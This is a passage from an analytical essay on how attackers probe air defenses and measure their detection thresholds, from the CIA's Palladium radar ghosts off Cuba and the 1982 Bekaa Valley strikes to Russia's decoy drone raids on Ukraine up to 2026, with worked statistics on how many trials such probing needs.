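Poteat's group still had to find out which ghosts the Soviets saw. The group considered various Soviet reactions, then discovered that the Americans could monitor certain Soviet communication links, which revealed in real time what the Soviets were detecting and tracking. From then on, every operation had a CIA team to run the ghost, an NSA team to listen and a military team to support them. They worked from ground bases, ships and submarines against radar sites around the world.

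### The spheres off Havana

Poteat describes an operation in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A destroyer from Key West carried the Palladium equipment to a position off Havana, with only its antenna just above the Soviet radars' horizon. The team created a ghost that looked like an American fighter about to fly over Cuba. A Navy submarine had slipped into Havana Bay. Once the early-warning radar was tracking the ghost, the submarine was to surface briefly and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes into the ghost's path.

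The Americans expected the fighter to make the SA-2 crews switch on their Fan Song radars and report the spheres as well. The smallest sphere they reported would show the smallest aircraft they could detect and track. The ghost always appeared in the same direction from the radar as the destroyer, so the destroyer, the submarine and the ghost had to stay in line with the radar.

Spheres make good standards because they look the same from every side. A metal sphere that is large compared with the radar's wavelength has a cross-section of $\pi a^2$, where $a$ is its radius. One with a radius of 56 centimeters has a cross-section of about one square meter, and halving the radius cuts that to a quarter. Spheres of this size would have suited the Fan Song, whose wavelength was around 10 centimeters, much better than an early-warning radar with a wavelength of more than a meter.

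The spheres may also resolve a conflict over dates. Poteat implies that precise measurements of Soviet radars came before Palladium. But Nance, writing in 1968, dates the first successful overseas deployments of the precision equipment to 1963, after the missile crisis, and lists a flight series that measured Fan Song radars in Cuba and East Germany that summer. In October 1962, the team might not have known the Fan Song's power well enough to give a ghost an exact size. The spheres could still have provided a scale, because a sphere's cross-section is the same whatever the radar's power.

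Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost aircraft, and the Palladium operator kept it just ahead of them. Then the NSA team heard a Cuban pilot tell his controllers that he had the aircraft in sight and was about to fire. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the ghost off.

Poteat writes that they got the answers they wanted, and that Palladium as a whole showed Soviet crews would detect and track the Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon. For an aircraft at 90,000 feet, the radar horizon is about 680 kilometers away. A crew that detected the Oxcart there would have more than 11 minutes' warning. The CIA decided to rely on the aircraft's speed, height and electronic countermeasures, and the flights over the Soviet Union never took place.

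The work also produced cross-section goals for later stealth aircraft, which the F-117 fighter and the B-2 bomber eventually met, according to Poteat. He gives no figures, but the fourth-power rule suggests how demanding the goals must have been. Cutting a detection range from 400 kilometers to 50 requires shrinking the cross-section about 4,100-fold. At Mach 3.3, an aircraft covers those last 50 kilometers in less than a minute, which is less time than an SA-2 crew needed to prepare a launch.

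Both accounts are a participant's recollections, written more than 35 years later. Smith confirms the need for unusually precise data and some results of the measuring flights. Nance describes those flights at length but does not mention Palladium.

### How many ghosts it takes

In the experiment, the Americans chose the size of the target and observed whether the Soviets reported it. The threshold lay somewhere between the sizes the Soviets reported and those they did not. An attacker who can get only a label from a classifier must do the same kind of search.

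Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 0.01 and 10 square meters. Engineers measure such ratios in decibels, where 10 decibels is a factor of 10 and 30 decibels a factor of 1,000, so this range is 30 decibels wide. The quickest method is to try the middle, about 0.32 square meters. If the crew reports the ghost, the threshold is lower, and the next ghost should be 0.056 square meters. If the crew misses it, the next should be 1.8. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after $n$ answers its width is

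$$\frac{30}{2^n} \text{ decibels}$$

Five answers narrow the range to 0.94 decibels, which fixes the threshold to within a factor of about 1.24. Working upward one decibel at a time could take 30 ghosts. Poteat does not say in what order his team tried different sizes. The spheres were less flexible because the submarine released a set series, so nobody could change the next sphere in response to the last result. Their precision depended on how closely the sizes were spaced.

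This calculation assumes every answer is correct. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, all five will be right only 59 percent of the time. An early wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the range. Flying three ghosts of each size and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 87 percent but requires 15 ghosts. Mistakes are most likely when a ghost's size is close to the threshold, but those mistakes matter least because the search still ends nearby.

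In practice, the threshold is blurred because receiver noise varies from moment to moment and an operator may glance away, so the same ghost can appear on one run and go unnoticed on the next. The probability of a report rises gradually with the ghost's size. The experimenter therefore has to define the threshold, for example as the size that the crew reports half the time, and estimate a probability instead of recording a single yes or no.

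If a ghost of one size flies $n$ times and the true probability of a report is $p$, the estimate will fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the truth about 95 percent of the time. The uncertainty is greatest when $p$ is one half. To bring it down to 0.1, $n$ must be

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

That is for one size, one radar and one set of conditions. Narrowing the uncertainty to 0.05 takes four times as many runs.

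The formula also assumes independent runs, which would be hard to arrange with a live crew. A ghost Oxcart takes about five minutes to cover 300 kilometers, so 96 runs back to back would take more than eight hours. Long before the end, the operators would probably become suspicious, bored or much better at spotting the ghost. The experimenters could spread the runs over many sites, but they would then measure an average of different radars and crews. A team with only a few runs can hope to find roughly where the threshold lies, but not how sharp it is.

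### A threshold that belongs to the whole system

The Americans were observing reports, which depended on more than the receiver's sensitivity. Suppose the radar displays a certain ghost clearly on 90 percent of runs, the operator notices 80 percent of those blips, and 70 percent of the sightings go out over a link that the NSA can monitor. The Americans would then hear about the ghost on only about half of the runs ($0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.5$). A better-trained operator, or an order to report faint contacts, would change that result even if the radar stayed the same.

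Poteat described the smallest visible blip as a measure of both the radar's sensitivity and the operators' skill. A mission planner may not need to separate the two, because an aircraft has to get past the whole system, but an engineer has to separate them to predict what happens when the Soviets replace the crew or improve the receiver.

The mixture affects the two main findings differently. Reports of a ghost the size of the Oxcart showed that the system could detect such an aircraft, whatever each part contributed. The goals for later stealth aircraft relied on a lack of reports, which is weaker evidence because a crew might have seen a small ghost and dismissed it as a bird. The same crew could behave differently in a war.

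A pilot's or radar operator's report can also be wrong. The Cuban pilot said he could see the ghost aircraft, though none was there. In August 1964, radar operators on the American destroyer Maddox logged an attack by torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, and the White House asked whether someone could have fooled the radar electronically. Poteat had about an hour and little information, and he accepted the operators' word that the boats were real. He later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas and that the blips had never formed steady tracks toward the ships, and he concluded that there had been no boats.

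An observer can correctly report that a radar detected something but be wrong about what it detected. American submarine captains asked Poteat's group how Chinese radars could detect something as small as a periscope. The group was sure that they could not, and suggested that the radars were detecting a second mast, about the size of a totem pole, that carried electronic equipment. After the submarines lowered these masts, the Chinese no longer detected the submarines.

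### The velocity gates of February 2023

A radar system can also have a threshold for speed. Radars receive echoes from birds, weather and the ground, and showing all of them would make aircraft hard to find. A radar can use the Doppler effect to tell them apart. An object approaching at speed $v$ raises the frequency of its echo by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, the shift is 5,000 hertz for an airliner approaching at 250 meters per second and 400 hertz for a balloon approaching at 20 meters per second. A filter that discards small shifts removes the balloon's echo as well as most of the clutter.

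NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that monitors North American airspace, changed such filters after a large Chinese balloon crossed the continent in early 2023. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. From 10 to 12 February, fighters shot down three much smaller objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. The Department of Defense transcript *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023) records NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, discussing the sudden increase at a briefing on 12 February.

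"Radars essentially filter out information based on speed," VanHerck said. Operators set what he called velocity gates to remove slow clutter, and NORAD had adjusted some of them to see smaller objects better. He thought the adjustments and a heightened state of alert explained the new detections. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said only that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" them.

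Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, VanHerck's Canadian deputy, gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary committee five days later. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, NORAD had reviewed its data after the Chinese balloon and changed the filter to admit slower objects with smaller radar cross-sections. He said this had probably made the later detections possible. The change also risked more false contacts, since a radar can pick up birds or windblown dust.

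Including slow objects in the radar picture also gave fighter crews more work. On the evening of 11 February, F-15s searched near the Canadian border for a radar contact but found nothing before dark, and the radar operators lost the contact. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared farther east. VanHerck thought both contacts were probably the object that a fighter shot down over Lake Huron the next day.

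The filters do not explain everything NORAD missed. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) recounts that the military learned of four earlier Chinese balloons from intelligence agencies, not from its own radars. VanHerck attributed this to a "domain awareness gap." The gates may have contributed to that gap, but so may a simple lack of coverage. Pelletier told the Standing Committee on National Defence (*Evidence*, 2023) that there were radar gaps along parts of the 2023 balloon's route over Canada. NORAD still tracked that balloon for most of its flight over Canada, so the gates did not hide it.

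There is also no public evidence that China sent the balloon to find the threshold. The American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said China was using it to surveil strategic sites, while China called it a weather research airship that had blown off course. The three smaller objects were probably harmless. Searchers recovered none of them, but Glesby and Lackenbauer think the one over the Yukon most likely belonged to an Illinois hobby club that launches inexpensive balloons about three feet across.

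In this case the defenders found the threshold themselves by looking again at data they already had, and they changed it within days. An outside observer's measurement of the old setting in January would have been out of date by mid-February. VanHerck said publicly that NORAD had lowered the gates, but he did not say to what speed.

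## The Bekaa Valley in 1982

On 9 June 1982, in Operation Mole Cricket 19, the Israeli Air Force attacked 19 Syrian missile batteries in and around Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. It destroyed most of them in about two hours without losing an aircraft. Israeli drones had been flying over the batteries for more than a year, so the case covers a defense from first observation to destruction. Israel still kept the details secret 34 years later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* (2016). Most of the public account comes from interviews with participants and from American officers who studied the battle afterwards.

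### From the 1973 war to the missiles in the valley

Israel had suffered badly from SAMs in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise. It lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties in the first three days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002). At that loss rate, about 4 percent per sortie, a pilot who flew 20 sorties would have had only a 43 percent chance of returning from all of them. Enemy fighters were a minor danger by comparison. Hurley (1989) writes in *The Bekaa Valley Air Battle, June 1982* that Israel lost only five aircraft in air combat during the whole war.

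The SA-6 was especially troublesome because its radar and launchers travel on tracked vehicles. Amos Amir, a head of operations in the Israeli Air Force, told The Jerusalem Post that Egyptian crews kept moving their batteries, so pilots would reach the reported position and find nothing. After the war he helped plan a command center that would show where each battery was at that moment, "not where they were 10 hours ago."

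Israel had also tried decoys in 1973. According to NOVA's *Firebee 1241 (Israel)*, Israel's American-built Firebee drones drew 43 Egyptian missiles on the second day of the war, and these were Egypt's entire stock. The claim about the stock cannot be right, because Egypt had more than 150 missile systems, so the figure of 43 may also be unreliable.

On 28 April 1981, Israeli fighters shot down two Syrian helicopters over Lebanon. Syria moved three SA-6 batteries into the Bekaa Valley the next day. It had already planned the move and used the loss of the helicopters as the trigger, according to the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), a joint memorandum by several American intelligence agencies. When Israel invaded Lebanon on 6 June 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization, its air force had plans to attack 14 batteries. Two days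 later, drones spotted five more SA-6 batteries on their way from the Golan Heights, for a total of 19.

*The 1982 Israeli War in Lebanon* (Clarke et al., 1983), a study by ten officers at the US National War College, lists 40 to 60 SA-6 launch vehicles with 180 missiles ready to fire. There were also 33 older SA-2 and SA-3 missiles on their launchers and 450 to 500 antiaircraft guns.

### What the drones learned beforehand

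Syrian crews were firing at the drones within a month of the first deployment. In late May 1981, Israel said missiles fired from inside Syria had brought down a pilotless reconnaissance aircraft over Lebanon, the third it had lost since the crisis began, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Syrians down Israeli drone*. A crew has to track a drone to shoot at it, usually by radar, so each loss could have given Israel a recording of a real engagement, but the news report doesn't mention what the drones carried.

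*The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a case study for the US Air Force's staff college, describes two types of Israeli drone. The Mastiff carried a stabilized television camera and a panoramic camera. The Scout carried receivers that picked up signals from Syrian radars. Both could relay what they collected to command posts on the ground and in the air. Israeli analysts could use the recorded signals to "fingerprint" the radars, which Clary describes as identifying the exact frequencies the Syrians used.

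The drones may have provoked fewer of the recorded radar signals than it seems. Clary writes that Syrian crews turned on their radars often and used more of them than they needed when practicing engagements. He also thinks that the slow Mastiffs and Scouts had drawn little interest over the previous year. If so, much of what the Scouts recorded was routine training, which a receiver on a mountain might also have picked up. The drones probed the defense only on days when crews tracked them or fired at them, and otherwise only listened.

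The evidence for the prewar recordings is also thin. Clary used only published sources. Hurley's statement that drones fingerprinted the radars rests on a January 1983 trade magazine article about Elta, the Israeli electronics company. Time's *Lebanon Invasion*, written soon after the strikes, mentions only that drones had "probably recorded" the frequencies. David Ivry, who commanded the Israeli Air Force in 1982, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the intelligence-gathering effort was enormous, but the magazine credits the story of drones testing the radars to other, unnamed sources. It also cites the journalist Seymour Hersh, who wrote that clandestine operations in May 1982 produced extensive data on the missiles' frequencies and radar coverage. The accounts broadly agree on the drones but may all derive from the same few press reports, and the frequencies may also have come from other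 sources.

Israel could use the frequencies to concentrate its jamming. Operators who know which 10 megahertz a radar is using can put 50 times as much jamming power there as they could if they had to cover a band 500 megahertz wide. The frequencies also helped with anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions. According to Time, crews could tune the seeker of the American-built Shrike precisely to a radar's frequency and fire from as far as 25 miles away.

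For its target list, Israel needed the batteries' positions more than their frequencies. It got the positions from photographs, and since most of the batteries stayed where they were, a photograph from the spring was still useful in June. Israeli pilots practiced for more than a year against copies of the sites in the Negev desert. Five batteries arrived just before the attack, so Israel had to find them with drones on the day, although it could already have known how an SA-6 radar behaved.

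On the ground, meanwhile, the army was using feints. In the 13 months before the invasion, Israeli forces held eight exercises near the Lebanese border that looked like the start of an attack. Clarke and colleagues write that Syria stopped responding seriously after the fifth, and that the ninth such maneuver was the invasion itself. The Israelis learned from the feints that Syria had grown used to the maneuvers. In the air, they needed Syrian crews to react to the decoys, because a crew that ignored one would keep its radar off.

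### Baiting the radars on 9 June

Ivry planned to attack at noon but postponed until 2 p.m. while waiting for the cabinet's approval. (Clarke and colleagues put the start at 3 p.m.) When the Israeli aircraft took off, Syria ordered its patrols to land. Ivry believed that Syrian commanders wanted their missile crews free to shoot at anything in the air.

A large group of decoys, some gliding and some powered, approached from the south and west. Clary identifies them as air-launched Samsons and ground-launched Delilahs, which resembled attacking aircraft on radar much more closely than the slow Scouts did. The Syrians fired most of their available missiles at the decoys. Clary does not say how many decoys there were, but if the batteries had 213 missiles ready and fired two at each target, about 107 decoys would have emptied every launcher.

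Clary and Clarke's group both write that the decoys approached with the afternoon sun behind them, which hampered the Syrians' optical sights and forced them to rely on radar. The effect was probably small, because at two or three o'clock in June the sun over Lebanon is more than 40 degrees above the horizon, while a distant aircraft is only a few degrees above it. Glare may have bothered the crews, but a decoy would have had the sun directly behind it only when it was close and high.

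Receivers aboard an Israeli Boeing 707 confirmed that the radars were on and that the batteries had begun to reload. The 707 and other jammers waited for this confirmation before they started to blind the radars, because jamming earlier would have interfered with the listening. The same conflict between jamming and listening had forced the Americans to keep some EB-66s at a distance over Vietnam. Ivry described the problem as knowing when to jam.

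Artillery shelled the sites while F-4 Phantoms flew in low behind the hills and fired Shrike and Standard anti-radiation missiles. Some 60 to 80 fighter-bombers followed. The anti-radiation missiles did not hit every radar, but Clarke and colleagues write that the Syrians chose not to switch the surviving ones back on. Some crews kept launching missiles without radar guidance, which the Israeli pilots could easily avoid.

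The use of drones as bait on the day of the attack is better supported than accounts of what they recorded beforehand. Clarke and colleagues drew on interviews with American defense officials and Israeli officers, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency cleared their chapter for publication. The article based on Ivry's interview also describes drones going in first to make the Syrians turn on their radars.

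### How many batteries and aircraft

The published totals differ partly because they cover different periods.

| Source | Missile batteries destroyed | Syrian aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The Jerusalem Post | 15 of 19 in 110 minutes on 9 June, the rest over the following days | 90 on 9 June, 97 over three days |
| Hurley | 17 on 9 June, 2 on 10 June | 29 on 9 June, about 35 on 10 June, at least 87 by the end of July |
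| Clary | 17 of 19 in a 10-minute attack | 85 by the end of the operation in Lebanon |
| Clarke and colleagues | 16 to 19 sites disabled | 85 in the battle for air superiority |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 19 within two hours | About 26 in half an hour, 82 by the cease-fire on 11 June |

The counts of destroyed batteries differ, but in all of them Israel destroyed or disabled most of the batteries on the first afternoon. A battery that lost its radar but kept its launchers may count as destroyed in one source and not in another. Higher totals also include later attacks. About two weeks after the first attack, Ivry ordered a strike on four newly arrived batteries and believed his pilots hit three. Hurley also cites a trade article whose title gives the score as 28 to nothing, which probably covers the rest of the summer.

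The most credible range for Syrian aircraft losses is 82 to 87. The Jerusalem Post's figure of 90 for a single afternoon is about three times Hurley's and close to what other sources give for the whole battle, so the writer may have attributed the total to the first day. The same article also says that the operation took place at night but that the aircraft took off at 1:45 p.m. Syria announced at the time that it had shot down 19 Israeli aircraft on 9 June and lost 14 of its own. A senior Syrian source later admitted to losing more than 80 pilots, according to *How U.S. plane helped Israel win a war*, a 1984 press report.

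Hurley lists a few helicopters, a reconnaissance Phantom and an A-4 Skyhawk among Israel's losses by the end of July.

### How much the probing explains

The drones' recordings had little to do with the air battle. Israeli controllers in E-2C radar planes could see Syrian fighters as they took off and direct Israeli pilots to attack from the side, where the Syrians' warning receivers did not work. Jammers cut Syrian pilots off from their ground controllers, and a Western observer watched some of them fly figure-eights with no idea what to do next. Stephens (2018), in *On Target*, calls the battle the first networked air war, and networking seems to explain the loss of the 80 or so Syrian aircraft much better than probing does.

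Syria had made its missile batteries easy to find by leaving most of them in the same place for months. Leonard Perroots, a director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that the Syrians put their radars in the valley instead of on the hills "because they didn't want to dig latrines." The smoke they used to hide the sites made them easier to see from the air. Hurley notes that the Syrians ignored a Soviet military journal's advice to move mobile batteries regularly and build dummy sites. They could also have kept their radars off for longer, as Serbian crews did in 1999.

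The value of the decoys and the earlier recordings depends largely on which weapon did most of the damage, and participants and outside studies disagree about that. An anti-radiation missile needs a radar that is transmitting on a known frequency, so it benefits from both the recordings and the decoys. A bomb that an airman steers by television needs only a position, which a photograph can supply. Avi Barber, who commanded a Phantom squadron in the attack, told The Jerusalem Post that his crews used television-guided bombs, which they could release from 32 kilometers away. They planned to drop four on each battery. At two bombs per aircraft, 15 batteries would have taken 30 aircraft loads. The Post's account does not mention anti-radiation missiles, but Clary and Clarke's group say these missiles opened the attack, and Ivry's interviewer gives them the main role.

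If Barber's bombs destroyed most of the batteries, prewar recordings of the radars mattered mainly because they helped jammers protect his aircraft, though that help could still have been large. Eliahu Yitzhaki, who led the air force's electronic warfare in 1982, recalled that missiles hit all four aircraft in an attack on Egyptian batteries on 17 October 1973. The air force then planned a raid with its electronic warfare specialists, and every aircraft came back unharmed. This was only one raid, and the pilots also flew higher, so the difference may not have been due to the jamming.

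The four batteries that arrived later in June 1982 are a better comparison. Ivry ordered the strike on them after a missile fired from inside Syria shot down a Phantom in the area. The crews in Lebanon kept moving and hid in villages, but drones followed them with cameras until they came into the open. Israel apparently still destroyed three of the four, so it could attack moving batteries if it could watch them continuously. This suggests that moving would have made the batteries attacked on 9 June harder to hit but might not have saved most of them, and that live video was at least as important as the old recordings.

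The CIA memorandum might have settled some of this, but censors removed nearly all of its pages on air operations before its release in 2021, and the remaining text does not mention drones. It attributes Israel's advantage to leadership, training, motivation and command and control, and describes the air war as confirming tactical lessons Israel already knew. It also reports that the Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons for the defeat rather than how they had used them.

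Hurley's main conclusion was that the US Air Force should not draw too many lessons from the battle. The Israelis outnumbered the Syrian Air Force by about three to two, had practiced a single mission for a year, and had spent years flying over the valley and observing an enemy who changed very little. The Syrians started to adapt after their defeat. By 23 July, American analysts studying reconnaissance images had spotted what were probably new Syrian tactics against anti-radiation missiles, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Probable Syrian Counter-Antiradiation Missile Tactics Syria-Lebanon Border SAM Site S25* (1982).

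The available evidence suggests that probing helped the operation but does not fully explain its success. The evidence is strongest for the decoys, which made crews turn on their radars and waste missiles just before the strike. The months of drone flights probably improved the jamming and the tuning of the Shrike missiles, but nobody outside Israel can tell how much of the information used for this came from reactions that the drones provoked.

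### Iraq in 1991 and Azerbaijan in 2020

The United States baited Iraq's radars on a larger scale in the opening nights of the Gulf War air campaign in January 1991. Air Force teams in Saudi Arabia launched just under 40 BQM-74s, small jet drones that the Navy normally used as targets. Navy and Marine Corps aircraft released more than 100 gliding decoys. Iraqi crews turned on their radars and fired at the drones and decoys, and aircraft behind them attacked the radars with anti-radiation missiles.

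American aircraft had been recording Iraqi signals from outside the border since the previous August. The Americans may also have had a source that Israel lacked in 1982, because France was in the coalition and French companies had built Kari, the network that connected Iraq's radars and command posts. Iraqi radar activity fell sharply within days, but stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters had also attacked the same defenses, so the effect of the decoys is hard to isolate.

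Azerbaijan used much older aircraft in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020. It converted Antonov An-2s, single-engine biplanes that first flew in 1947, to fly without a crew and sent them toward Armenian positions. An An-2 has a wingspan of about 18 meters and doesn't need a Luneburg lens to return the radar echo of a real aircraft. A battery that fired at one revealed its position to Azerbaijani drones overhead, which could attack the battery or direct other weapons at it.

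The observers did not need to record the radar's frequency because they could see a missile launch on camera, and they could use what they learned within minutes. Analysts working from photographs and videos counted roughly a dozen lost An-2s, but that count does not show how many batteries the biplanes exposed. Many Armenian systems were old, short-range models that could not reach the drones overhead, and Azerbaijani operators could have found some of them without decoys.

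## Repeated raids as experiments

Israel prepared for a year to destroy the Syrian batteries in one afternoon, but Russia's air war against Ukraine has had no such decisive day. Russia began systematic attacks on civilian infrastructure in September 2022, and in May 2026 it launched an average of 242 long-range drones a night. In a campaign this long, planners can experiment without separate probes, because every attack also tests the defense. They can vary the route, height, timing or mix of armed drones, decoys and missiles, see what gets through, and repeat what works.

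### What a raid can tell the attacker

Suppose a planner sends 250 drones along each of two routes, and the defense stops 90 percent on the first and 85 percent on the second. The second route looks better, but the gap could be luck. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares stopped and $n$ drones fly each route, the difference between them has a 95 percent margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

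The margin here is 6 percentage points, more than the gap itself. Four raids of the same size would cut it to 3 points. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, part of a monthly series that the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation helps publish, Welsch counted about four waves a month, each of more than 500 drones, in spring 2026. In theory, a planner could detect a five-point advantage within a month.

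In practice it would take longer. The formula treats each drone as a separate trial, but all the drones on one route meet the same crews, jammers and weather that night. If one helicopter crew shoots down more drones than usual, dozens of results change together, so the planner is comparing four nights rather than 2,000 independent drones.

The nights also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of one change. Ukraine's General Staff said that in October 2026 Russia regularly changed routes and heights, launched decoys and combined drones with missiles, according to the Ukrainian news report *Знешкодили майже 5 тисяч безпілотників* (24tv.ua, 2026). Even two options for each of these four choices give 16 combinations. At four large raids a month, trying each combination once would take four months, and the defense would have changed by then. A better experiment would keep some drones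 flying the old way on the same night as a control group. An outsider cannot tell whether Russian planners do this. If they change tactics only after an unusually bad night, they will probably see an improvement even if the change has no effect, because the next night is likely to be closer to average.

The planner also has to know which drones arrived. Ukraine's Air Force publishes daily counts of the drones it stopped, which Russia can compare with its own launch records, but a national total doesn't show which route worked. A drone with a radio link can report its position until the link fails, but a missile, a jammer or a crash could have caused the failure. Hits on the ground are also an unreliable guide. Welsch estimated that 25 percent of the drones that got past the defenses in May 2026 missed their targets.

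### Camera drones and empty decoys

In 2024, Andriy Cherniak, a spokesman for the Ukrainian intelligence service HUR, told Reuters that Russia had used two new types of foam and plywood drone in five attacks over the previous two to three weeks. One type carried a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card to send pictures over the mobile phone network. "They identify where our mobile groups are positioned," he said, referring to the small teams that shoot at drones with machine guns. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's intel tells of Russia's drones used to locate air defenses* reports his remarks.

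The other type carried little or no explosive. From the ground it looked almost the same as an attack drone, so Ukrainian crews had to shoot at it, which revealed their positions. Cherniak thought the new drones cost perhaps $10,000 each. They could fly at 1,000 meters, which he said was beyond the reach of machine guns and automatic rifles.

A camera drone flying in the same group as a decoy could film the guns that fired at the decoy. But a machine-gun team can drive away after a raid, so a map of such teams may be useful for only a few hours. Russia could use the map immediately to steer the drones still in the air, or collect positions over many nights to learn which areas the teams usually cover. Cherniak said Russia wanted to know where all the air defenses were, but did not say how it used that information.

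Sources closer to the Russian side emphasize confusing Ukraine's defenders and wasting their ammunition. *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, takes its title from the code name of a late-2022 Russian plan that used physical decoys rather than electronic echoes. A person familiar with Russian drone production said the idea was to create "complete uncertainty" about whether a drone was a weapon or "essentially a foam toy." The Russian newspaper Izvestia said the aim was to make Ukraine waste ammunition before the armed drones arrived. Neither mentioned finding the defenses, although the Associated Press also described a decoy with a live camera that located Ukrainian positions and transmitted them in its last moments of flight.

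Downed drones provide the clearest physical evidence. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organization, reported in the fall of 2025 that Russia had fitted cameras and radio modems to Gerbera drones. Ukrainian forces had intercepted one with two cameras for spotting the small interceptor drones that Ukraine flies into attacking drones. A Ukrainian commander near Pokrovsk said that Russian forces increasingly used modified Gerberas for reconnaissance because they cost less than purpose-built reconnaissance drones. The modifications appeared in the fall of 2024, but Russia didn't use them on a large scale until about a year later.

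Russia has therefore almost certainly used some cheap drones to look for Ukrainian defenses, though none of these accounts gives the share that carried cameras or connects the pictures to a later strike. There is much broader evidence that decoys use up ammunition and attention. In the spring of 2025, Euromaidan Press, summarizing an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reported that gunners sometimes fired 30 to 40 programmable shells at one drone without hitting it. At about $9,000 a shell, that is $270,000 to $360,000 of wasted ammunition, enough to justify the cost of a decoy even if nobody records how the defenders react.

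The same decoy flight can both distract air defenses and probe them. Konyk's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* reports that dozens of Parodiya decoys circled over the Kyiv region on 2 May 2026, after an absence of several months. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said they were there to distract the defenses and that Russia was constantly testing new tactics. Circling would also give a receiver more time to record radar signals, but he did not report finding any receivers.

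Beskrestnov also said that Russia had begun attaching dummy air-to-air missiles to Shaheds to frighten Ukrainian aircrews and draw interceptor units. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* dates the first sighting of a real missile on a Shahed to late 2025. The dummies exploit a reaction Ukrainian crews had learned from the real missile, but Russian planners could have predicted that reaction without an experiment.

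### How many of the drones are decoys

Ukrainian crews cannot tell how many approaching drones are decoys. Yurii Ihnat, an Air Force spokesman, told the Associated Press that radar showed only a point with a speed, direction and altitude. One Ukrainian soldier said he knew what a drone had carried only after shooting it down. Estimates of the proportion of decoys have to rely on indirect evidence, such as wreckage and factory output.

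In November 2024, Beskrestnov and the person familiar with Russian production told the Associated Press that unarmed decoys made up more than half the drones. The factory in Tatarstan was reportedly building about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day. In early 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* used production ratios to estimate that armed Shaheds made up only about a third of launches, but called the number "extremely uncertain."

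The decoy share then fell to about 40 percent in October 2025 and 38 percent in December, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) classified 3,065 of December's 5,131 drones as strike drones and the other 40 percent as non-strike drones. In February 2026 the monitor put Shahed-type drones at around 63 percent and described the rest as largely Gerberas.

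The February figure is the latest for a single month. *Over 8,000 drones a month*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, gives 35 to 40 percent for large raids in 2026, and Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports a forecast of 30 to 40 percent for May. The official Ukrainian tally for October 2026 puts propeller-driven Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas in a single category. Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) is a pseudonymous compilation of both sides' figures. It judged that few of November's drones were Parodiyas but gave no number.

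The estimated number of decoys rose even as their share of the drones fell. Half of the 1,889 drones that the Associated Press counted in October 2024 would be about 950 decoys, and 37 percent of the 5,059 launched in February 2026 would be about 1,900.

### Higher, then faster

Russia changed how its drones flew as well as what they carried. By November 2024, many flew at 2,000 to 3,000 meters and descended only for the final approach, a Ukrainian sharpshooter told the Associated Press. By the following spring, Russia was launching hundreds at once from several directions. The drones advanced through corridors 60 to 70 kilometers wide, often behind a lead drone, and Ukraine had too few helicopters to cover corridors that wide, according to the analysis that Euromaidan Press summarized.

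Ukraine stopped more than 90 percent of Russia's drones at the start of 2025 but just under 80 percent in October, according to an ABC News analysis reported by Espreso (2025). The drop could mean that Russia had found gaps in the defenses through trial and error. But the number of drones nearly tripled over the year to October 2025, and a defense with a fixed number of guns and helicopters would have stopped a smaller share even if Russia had learned nothing.

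Flying higher did not require much learning either. Russian planners knew roughly how far a machine gun can shoot, and drones flying above that range would avoid every gun team. The planners might have used camera drones to confirm that Ukraine relied on such guns, but Ukrainian soldiers had appeared in public with them for years.

After that, interceptions recovered. The table gives the monitor's figures for drones shot down or stopped by jamming. The April total and the last two counts of unstopped drones are calculated from the monitor's percentages.

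| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,077 |
| November 2025 | 5,444 | 84% | 884 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 987 |
| April 2026 | about 6,600 | 89% | 722 |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | about 570 |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 86.8% | about 640 |

If Russia was using its raids as experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Ukraine's defenses improved faster than Russia's attacks. Russia launched 42 percent more drones in May than in October, but 41 percent fewer got past the defenses. Welsch credits better coordination and new interceptor drones. He also concludes that saturation attacks were no more successful than smaller ones. During a very large raid on 2 June, Ukraine stopped 92 percent of the drones and 96 percent of the Kh-101 cruise missiles.

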